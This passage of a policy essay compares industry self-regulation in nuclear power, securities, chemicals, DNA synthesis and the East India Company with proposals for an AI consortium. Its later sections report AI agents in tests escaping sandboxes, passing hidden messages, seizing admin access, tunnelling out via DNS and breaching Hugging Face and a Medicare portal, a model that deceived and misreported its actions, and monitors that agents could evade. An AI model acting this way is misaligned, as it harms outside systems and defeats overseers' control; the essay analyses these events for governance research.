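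Those firms were market makers, dealers that quote a price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. They keep the difference, called the spread. At the time, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for many Nasdaq stocks the dealers quoted only even eighths, such as $20.00 and $20.25, and avoided odd eighths, such as $20.125. The smallest spread in those stocks was therefore 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, when a 12.5-cent spread would have reduced the loss to $125.

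The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996) accused 24 firms of fixing prices. A dealer who offered a better price might get angry phone calls or find that others refused to trade. Investigators found no sign that the dealers had ever met to make an express agreement, and the dealers had apparently kept up the practice through habit and retaliation. The firms settled without admitting to price fixing and, among other things, had to record their traders' telephone calls and have a compliance officer listen to a sample.

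The NASD had known about the problem for years. According to the SEC's 1996 report, one of its committees discussed the practice in June 1990, called it an "ethic" of the market, and left it to a trade association of the same dealers. In 1992, a senior NASD executive warned his colleagues in a memo that dealers were pressuring others who narrowed their spreads, but the NASD still didn't investigate. When a 1994 academic study suggested that dealers were tacitly colluding, the NASD paid for research to discredit it. Its agreement with one outside economist let it block publication of his work by paying $1,000, because of possible "negative publicity".

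The SEC traced this failure to the dealers' influence. Committees of industry members could veto the staff's proposed disciplinary cases and then judge those that went ahead. In New York, committees made up largely of market makers' employees also delayed applications from firms likely to use an automatic trading system that market makers disliked. The people who understood the practice best were profiting from it, so their expertise did little to help the public.

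Outsiders forced the NASD to change. Academics and reporters exposed the practice, and the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* mentions an October 1994 series that helped do so. Two federal agencies investigated. The NASD accepted a board with a majority from outside the industry, gave its staff more independence in disciplinary cases and committed $100 million over five years to improving enforcement. *SEC Settles Nasdaq Price-Fixing Case; Cites Broad Supervisory Failures* reports that the SEC later fined 28 firms and 51 individuals a total of $26 million. Dealers also paid investors about $1 billion to settle a class action.

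Before 1975, if a self-regulatory organization broke its duties, the SEC could do little except write new rules or end the organization's registration, and it rarely acted. Congress changed the law that year, which is partly why the SEC could censure the NASD in 1996 and order specific reforms without closing it. A government supervisor of an AI consortium would likewise need penalties mild enough to use.

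FINRA succeeded the NASD in 2007, when the SEC (2007) approved the NASD's merger with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. It began with about 5,000 member firms and 3,000 employees, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. Small firms elected three governors, large firms three, and mid-size firms one. FINRA can fine firms or expel them, but the SEC must approve its rules and can review its punishments.

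Courts have been examining how much power a private regulator may have. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA's expulsion of Alpine Securities couldn't take effect before the SEC had a chance to review it. The law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) says the decision was narrow but left open the argument that Congress may not give a private body such power. In June 2026, another appeals court confirmed FINRA's authority over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about punishment without a jury trial (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). By October, a broker had asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

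An AI body built like FINRA would face the same objections in an emergency, when it might need to block a dangerous model within hours, before any agency had reviewed the evidence. A temporary freeze would probably be easier to defend than an immediate expulsion.

FINRA is also asking to undo part of the 1996 reform. On November 2, 2026, it asked the SEC to let industry members hold a majority of its board seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public members would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. FINRA argues that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest behind the scandal, and that professional staff now control enforcement. The first point is fair, but dealers still profit from gentle regulation whether or not their regulator owns a stock market. Hassabis's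 proposed AI board would also start with an independent majority, and its members could ask to change this once public attention had faded.

Small firms complain that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026) cites an analysis that found 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, while actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103. The increase doesn't prove bias, because small firms may have broken more rules. Founders of an AI consortium should still expect smaller developers to suspect bias.

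Shared control can be clumsy as well as self-interested. FINRA and the stock exchanges jointly run a database of American securities trades that regulators use to investigate misconduct. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that on November 20 the SEC proposed to take over the database because dividing control among 29 organizations had made it hard to administer.

Accounting offers a more encouraging example. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) describes how professional bodies founded an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent, with full-time members who had to give up their firms. Gadinis recommends this design for AI because he expects a federal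 AI agency to answer to the president. The accountants made these changes to gain the SEC's recognition, which shows that a government can help reform an industry body without running it.

### Chemical manufacturers

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies created a safety program called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on subjects like pollution, accidents and transport. For years they assessed their own compliance, and the association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

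Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the American program in a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

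Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. A company joins with all its plants, so they used the characteristics of its other plants to predict whether a given plant would be in the program. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical reductions. The method assumes that a company's other plants affect a plant's pollution only through membership, which might be wrong if a badly managed company runs all its plants badly.

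The same two economists found a very different effect on accidents. In a separate 2013 paper, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion damages their own plant as well as the industry's reputation, and is much easier for neighbors to notice than a gradual increase in emissions.

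The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. Neither pollution study covers this period, so their results describe the program when members graded themselves. The reliability of an outside audit also depends on the auditor's incentives. In an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

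The evidence is discouraging for AI agreements at level 1. A company could join a safety club because its record was poor, advertise its membership to customers and legislators, and change little. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, much as the ordinary plants in Gujarat did. A common fund that assigned and paid auditors would cost the companies little extra. The accident results suggest that an AI club might still reduce failures that would embarrass everyone, such as agents breaking into a hospital's computers. Members would have less incentive to act on harm that outsiders can't see, such as a model learning to behave well only during tests.

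### Makers of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that manufactures it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to buy parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to reduce this risk. Members agree to verify who their customers are and to screen orders against a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, specialists check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The member may then refuse the order and alert the authorities.

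The consortium has limited authority over access. It sets the screening protocol, but each manufacturer decides which of its own orders to fill. Because all members follow the same protocol, they don't lose impatient customers to one another by screening.

The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The protection is probably much weaker than that figure suggests, because a malicious buyer wouldn't choose a manufacturer at random and could keep trying until they found one that doesn't screen orders. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make short pieces of DNA themselves.

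Even companies that screen can miss disguised orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including some consortium members. Thirty-six filled the orders. The fragments were harmless, but the test suggests that the number of consortium members is a poor measure of safety unless someone tests them.

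AI has made screening harder, but cooperation has helped manufacturers respond. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the genes for toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They had warned software makers and manufacturers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. A level 1 body is best at sharing this kind of warning, and AI companies could handle newly discovered ways around their safeguards in the same way.

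Governments have been slower to deal with non-members. Starting in spring 2025, a United States framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, though private buyers could still have used suppliers that did not. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed with no replacement. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, and in early 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

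The same gap would be worse for an AI consortium. A DNA manufacturer outside the industry group is dangerous only if someone with bad intentions finds it, while an AI developer outside the consortium could build a dangerous system without meaning any harm. A consortium that covered 80% of the computing power used for training might still miss the project that built such a system.

### The East India Company

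In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For more than a century the company mostly traded from fortified ports. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and later the Mughal emperor's army, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. The company, which answered to shareholders in London, could now tax millions of Indians, and it used the money to pay for its army and buy goods for export. William Dalrymple estimates in *The Anarchy* (2019) that its army had grown to about 200,000 men by 1803.

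A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, while the East India Company ruled it. Warren Hastings, who became the company's governor there in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died and that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Historians dispute the death toll, but the tax figures show how little the company's income depended on the welfare of the people it ruled.

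Parliament had reasons not to interfere. From 1767 the company paid the British government £400,000 a year, some members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had grown rich in India bought seats for themselves. Letters took about six months to reach Calcutta, so ministers were always judging events long past. They gained an opening when the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. Parliament then took control in stages:

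- In 1773, the Regulating Act created a governor-general with a council, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India.
- In 1784, Pitt's India Act set up a government Board of Control that could direct the company's civil, military and tax policy. The directors kept most appointments.
- In 1813, Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except for tea.
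- In 1833, it ended the company's trading business altogether but left the company to govern India on the Crown's behalf.
- In 1853, it opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination and gave the Crown some of the directors' seats.
- In 1858, after a huge rebellion that had begun among the company's own soldiers, it transferred the government of India to the Crown.

The process took 85 years. Even the 1784 act, which gave ministers real control over policy, came 19 years after the company gained its power to tax Bengal. Parliament legislated mostly in response to emergencies, but the company's charter also came up for renewal every 20 years from 1793 to 1853, and ministers could demand concessions each time. An antitrust exemption for AI companies that expired every year would give officials the same opportunity far more often.

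Parliament had leverage because the company needed loans, a charter and the British navy's help. A company with a world-altering system might need nothing comparable from its host government. If the system could protect itself and earn its own money, a legislature that waited for the first disaster to act might have no leverage left.

When the Crown replaced the East India Company, Indians still had no say in who ruled them, and they didn't gain independence until 1947. Similarly, a government that took a decisive system from a consortium could end the companies' control without giving most of the people affected any more influence.

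### What made the difference

| Case | Shared fate among members | Visible breaches | Outside enforcer | Non-members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Strong: shared insurance and reputation | To inspectors and other chief executives, but rarely to the public | NRC, which can close a plant | None among American plants | Much better performance, though INPO shares the credit |
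| Securities dealers | Weak: many members profited from the abuse | Insiders knew for years before the public did | SEC and Justice Department | Federal law keeps most out of the market | Price-fixing, then reform under pressure |
| Chemical manufacturers | Stronger for accidents than for pollution | Accidents yes, emissions less so | None for the codes; separate pollution laws | Many | Fewer accidents, but more pollution than similar non-members |
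| Makers of synthetic DNA | Moderate: one attack could discredit all | Mostly only through deliberate tests | Weak and still changing | An estimated 20% of capacity | Useful cooperation with large gaps |
| East India Company | None with the people it ruled | Only after months of delay | Parliament, slowly | Indian states and rival European companies | Conquest and famine, then Crown rule |

INPO had almost every advantage, but it still struggled with Peach Bottom until the NRC intervened. An outside enforcer made the biggest difference in the case of the securities dealers, where industry experts had done nothing for years about a practice they understood well. But five cases can't show how often self-regulation works, especially since people tend to study famous successes and scandals.

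AI companies lack some of the advantages INPO had. In 1979, most American utilities had local monopolies, so one operator could explain a mistake to another without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same users, staff and investors. Nuclear inspectors could also compare reactors of similar design that had run for years, while an AI evaluator may have only a few weeks with a new model before the next one is released.

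The modern bodies also improved by learning from failures their industries survived. Three Mile Island led to INPO, and the Nasdaq scandal led to independent seats on the NASD's board. An AI consortium could learn in much the same way from incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it couldn't count on a second chance after misusing a world-altering system.

Above all, none of the four modern bodies has ever decided how to use a decisive technology. INPO inspects nuclear power stations, but governments have always controlled nuclear weapons. FINRA can expel a broker, and a DNA manufacturer can refuse an order, but neither action gives them power over a whole society. The four bodies' records are useful for designing inspections, boards and penalties at levels 1 to 4. The only example for level 5 is the East India Company, which was a single company with a monopoly, not a council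 of rivals. If it had shared its authority with rivals, they might have restrained it, or they might all have divided the territory among themselves.

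## Technical competence and speed in the companies' record

AI companies have a much shorter record than nuclear operators or securities dealers, but it is long enough to test their claim that they know more about their systems than anyone else and can act faster. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, they helped find thousands of flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times, at considerable cost. But the companies often took weeks or months to recognize a danger. In the most serious case, OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs and let the tests continue.

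### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the work in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They examined whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help people do harm, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. They turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the results reflect the models' own tendencies more than the protection a customer would have.

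Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exercise is good evidence that developers can detect bad behavior in models they didn't build. But it covered only models already on sale, whereas the incidents of 2026 began with models under test or in training. The results were also already dated when the companies published them on August 27, because OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company could make the other fix anything, so the exercise stayed at level 1, with a small step toward inspection.

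### Project Glasswing as a release decision

Anthropic went as far as level 4 in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing because attackers could have used the model to exploit software flaws. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All 11 are based in the United States, although people everywhere depend on the software they make.

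Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about six weeks, an average of over 200 each. The count is Anthropic's own. The update adds that people can no longer verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic's expertise had sped up the search, but repairs still depended on the people who maintain each program.

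Anthropic also expanded the project quickly. On June 2, eight weeks after the launch, it announced about 150 more organizations, roughly quadrupling the project's size. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with the partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's requirements.

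Anthropic therefore consulted widely, but it chose the members itself and set terms that it could change. The first agreements required partners to keep their findings confidential. A month later Anthropic let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Publishing helps defenders outside the project, but publishing before a repair is ready can also help attackers, and the people exposed to that risk had no vote on the decision.

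Glasswing shows that a developer can spot a dangerous ability before release and limit who gets access to it, but not that several competing developers could agree on the recipients.

### What OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was much less successful at controlling models within the company. To test how well its agents can hack, it turns off some safeguards and runs them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. In May 2026, agents in training found a way to leave one another messages, and by May 26 some of them had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams noticed both behaviors at about that time.

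On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed a software service that many of OpenAI's experiments shared. Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff then closed the routes they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

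OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand the importance of the message board that another team had seen in May. Somebody at the company had the information, but it didn't reach the people making the decision. A consortium could easily have the same problem. The other members would have heard about the June alarm only if OpenAI had reported it, and OpenAI's staff hadn't thought it serious enough to stop a test.

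Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, 54 days after its agents had first reached the internet without permission. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face already had.

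Containment had also failed inside OpenAI. The agents read 956 secrets stored on its systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI handled disclosure better once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, in a notice that it updated as the investigation continued (OpenAI, 2026).

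The investigation also shows how much a developer can learn after an incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed to pass, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended.

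Outsiders would have struggled to work this out without OpenAI's records. But OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It knew how to detect this kind of behavior but hadn't applied that knowledge to its internal tests.

OpenAI's control over the records also limited outside scrutiny. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The June 27 decision, the most important human judgment in the affair, fell outside those dates and got no comparable outside review.

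### Breaches that came to light later

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both admitted within weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure concerned three organizations and misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test therefore took place at least three months before the public heard about it. The timing suggests that the companies found some of these breaches only because the Hugging Face attack made them look.

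OpenAI's own search found many more incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was right to tell them, but the number is also a sign of how much its monitoring had missed.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions one of the most sensitive cases, in which an experimental OpenAI model got into a health system database in Australia. The model breached a portal for Medicare, the public insurance program, in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Officials therefore lost at least two months in which they could have checked for damage.

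Those dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew about the breach in June and failed to disclose it, or failed to detect it until its later review. To tell these failures apart, an AI consortium would need its members to record when they first saw a warning as well as when they confirmed a breach.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or withheld some of its own work at least five times that summer and autumn.

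| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model built for long tasks (described July 20) | Failures that its tests before deployment had missed | Unclear |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet (July) | The Hugging Face attack | Immediately after the incident, by OpenAI's account, but more than three weeks after the June 27 alarm |
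| Some training of its latest models, for two weeks (announced August 18) | The attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking | Within 29 days of linking its agents to the attack |
| All training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20 | About two and a half hours for the run itself, and up to six days for everything else |
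| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Tests that found deceptive behavior and a tendency to exceed instructions | Before the planned October launch |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case. The company sensibly used the failures to build new tests, but it discovered those failures only after putting the model into limited use.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for successful behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work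 on customer products continued during the pause.

OpenAI also adopted an emergency rule. If its monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they would be expected to pause the activity.

The September incident soon tested these arrangements. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It discovered that it could reach the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numbers, and used this route to question a public chatbot. After confirming that the chatbot could name the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to get more web access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

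Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff weren't sure whether they should stop the run themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the half hour in the August rule. OpenAI had become much better at detection since the summer, but containment had improved less.

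OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defenses, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. It had decided both when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart. A consortium would matter more for the second decision, because a company that has already lost a week or two of work has a strong incentive to believe its repairs are good enough.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will hold back a finished product. Rai reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. OpenAI could keep selling the predecessor, so it gave up less than it would have by withdrawing from the market. Whether a company would do the same while a rival was ahead depends on its commercial interests as much as its competence.

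### Comparing the speed of companies and legislatures

Legislatures took far longer to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on April 21, 2021, and it entered into force 1,198 days later, on August 1, 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until a year after that. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of product that the original draft barely covered.

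American states were faster. California's governor vetoed the state's first major attempt at a frontier AI law in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took about nine months from introduction to signature and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report certain critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

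The companies act on problems much faster than legislatures do, but a company that pauses is switching off its own machines and needs nobody else's consent. A law binds every developer it covers, including those that object, and the companies have been no faster than legislatures at producing rules that bind all of them. They founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and by November 2026, 40 months later, it still couldn't overrule a member. The EU took about 39 months to pass its AI Act.

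A pause is closer to an emergency order from a regulator, and regulators can act very quickly. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 planes of that model the next day. It could act that fast because Congress had given it the power long before and it employed people who understood aircraft. Legislatures are slow to create such powers, but an agency that already has them can act in hours. The need for speed is therefore as good an argument for setting up an AI agency in advance as for a consortium.

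A consortium would also be slower than one company. In September, OpenAI took hours to stop a single run even though it owned the model, the computers and the monitoring system. Five companies would also have to share the evidence, understand it and vote. AI agents can act faster than that. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. No committee, public or private, could have intervened in that time, so any holder of authority would need automatic stops that work.

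### Whether public bodies can match the expertise

The British government's AI Security Institute is the best test of whether the state can know as much as the companies. It opened in 2023 and examines frontier models, some of them before release, with the developers' consent. In December 2025, it reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined, though the task was getting harder. They needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

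The institute has also made a mistake much like the companies' own. OpenAI describes an institute test in which agents had to break into three connected, simulated networks. The institute told them which networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits. It also turned off the safeguards against hacking and gave the agents live internet access without specifying how they could use it. Some agents went beyond the simulation. A headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

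The institute found these cases itself and identified its own instructions as a possible cause. Its staff could evidently design a demanding test and investigate the results, but they were no better than the companies at predicting how agents would use an open connection. The companies therefore have no grounds to call public evaluators amateurs, although a government's own tests may still be unsafe.

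The US government has also found security flaws that a developer missed. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws the center discovered. The testers first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

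Private evaluators have done well with similar access. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI was already expanding the system and later said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

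These results suggest that much of the companies' advantage comes from access. Two outsiders learned important things about OpenAI's safeguards in three weeks once they could read its code and talk to its staff. But OpenAI controlled what the public learned. The evaluators gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary in October, having agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive details.

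The British institute has a similar weakness, because it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. A law that guaranteed access might solve that, but hiring more scientists wouldn't.

### Understanding a system and judging its use

Estlund's distinction between knowing best and having the right to decide also applies to routine testing. When OpenAI tested models for invented facts in the 2025 cross-testing, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Both companies could measure this accurately, but the measurements don't settle which behavior is better. A student with time to check the answers might prefer a model that answers more often, while a nurse looking up a dose might prefer one that declines more often.

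Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged the problem when she explained the GPT-6.1 decision. Rai quotes her as saying that for anything involving safety and alignment, "there's a trade-off". Suppose a new model finished twice as many long tasks as its predecessor but misreported its actions in 2% of long tasks, up from 1%. An engineer could establish those numbers, but whether the extra work was worth the extra misreporting would depend on who was using the model and who would suffer from the errors.

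The June 27 decision also involved this kind of judgment. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. They had to weigh the value of finishing the test against the risk of letting it run. Most of the harm from a wrong decision fell on people outside OpenAI, who didn't know about the test.

### The levels of authority that competence can support

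Developers have the strongest claim at level 1. They have tested one another's models, published what went wrong and warned software makers about thousands of flaws, and nobody else could have done all of this as well. At level 2 they would make useful members of inspection teams, as experienced operators on loan help inspect nuclear plants. They shouldn't choose the scope of the inspections or decide what the inspectors may publish, since outsiders have repeatedly found problems that insiders overlooked.

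OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can limit its own pace. They only weakly support joint authority at level 3, because each was one company's response to a specific scare and the general training pauses lasted no more than a couple of weeks. Amodei wants companies to agree on limits before anything goes wrong and keep to them for a year or more. None of them has tried that, and competition can lead a company to change its written commitment to pause.

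At level 4, Glasswing and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support giving developers a role in withholding models whose dangers engineers can measure, such as an ability to hack. Developers would be weaker judges of who deserves early access, and their decisions to resume or release need an outside check. The failures of detection also matter, because a release board can act only on dangers that its members notice and report.

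The companies' competence doesn't support authority at level 5. In the invented case, the owner would have to be right about what its system would do outside the laboratory, and in both July and September OpenAI's agents went places that OpenAI hadn't foreseen. The owner would also have to be right about how soon a foreign competitor would catch up, which its engineers might know less about than an intelligence agency would. A public authority facing the same decision would still need those engineers to explain the test results, and its own evaluators to check the explanation. It would have to arrange the evaluators' access before the emergency began.

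## Commercial interests in the companies' record

A company can understand a danger and still accept it because addressing it would cost too much. Frontier developers have made public safety promises for years, so outsiders can check which ones were kept. The developers have mostly kept the promises that cost little or helped sell products, and they have weakened several of the expensive ones. Members of a consortium would make promises to one another, and from level 3 upward those promises would be expensive.

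### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and protect the weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

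The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is information customers want anyway. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, which is expensive and which customers never see. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the individual scores.

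A company may have scored zero only because it disclosed nothing, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses to thieves. Other scores are too high. For example, companies that don't make audio or images automatically passed the questions about watermarking. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that a company did anything because it had promised to.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. However, companies earned the point for sharing information about risks mainly by belonging to the forum, and its members included most of the leading developers, which might have scored well without it. The gap is therefore less encouraging for a level 1 body than it looks.

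The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the institute's two-page summary, no company received a grade above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent catastrophes such as losing control of AI.

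The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one panelist, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates regulation. The panelists also chose how much weight to give each indicator. A grade of C is therefore an informed opinion, and other experts might have graded higher or lower. The evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect it.

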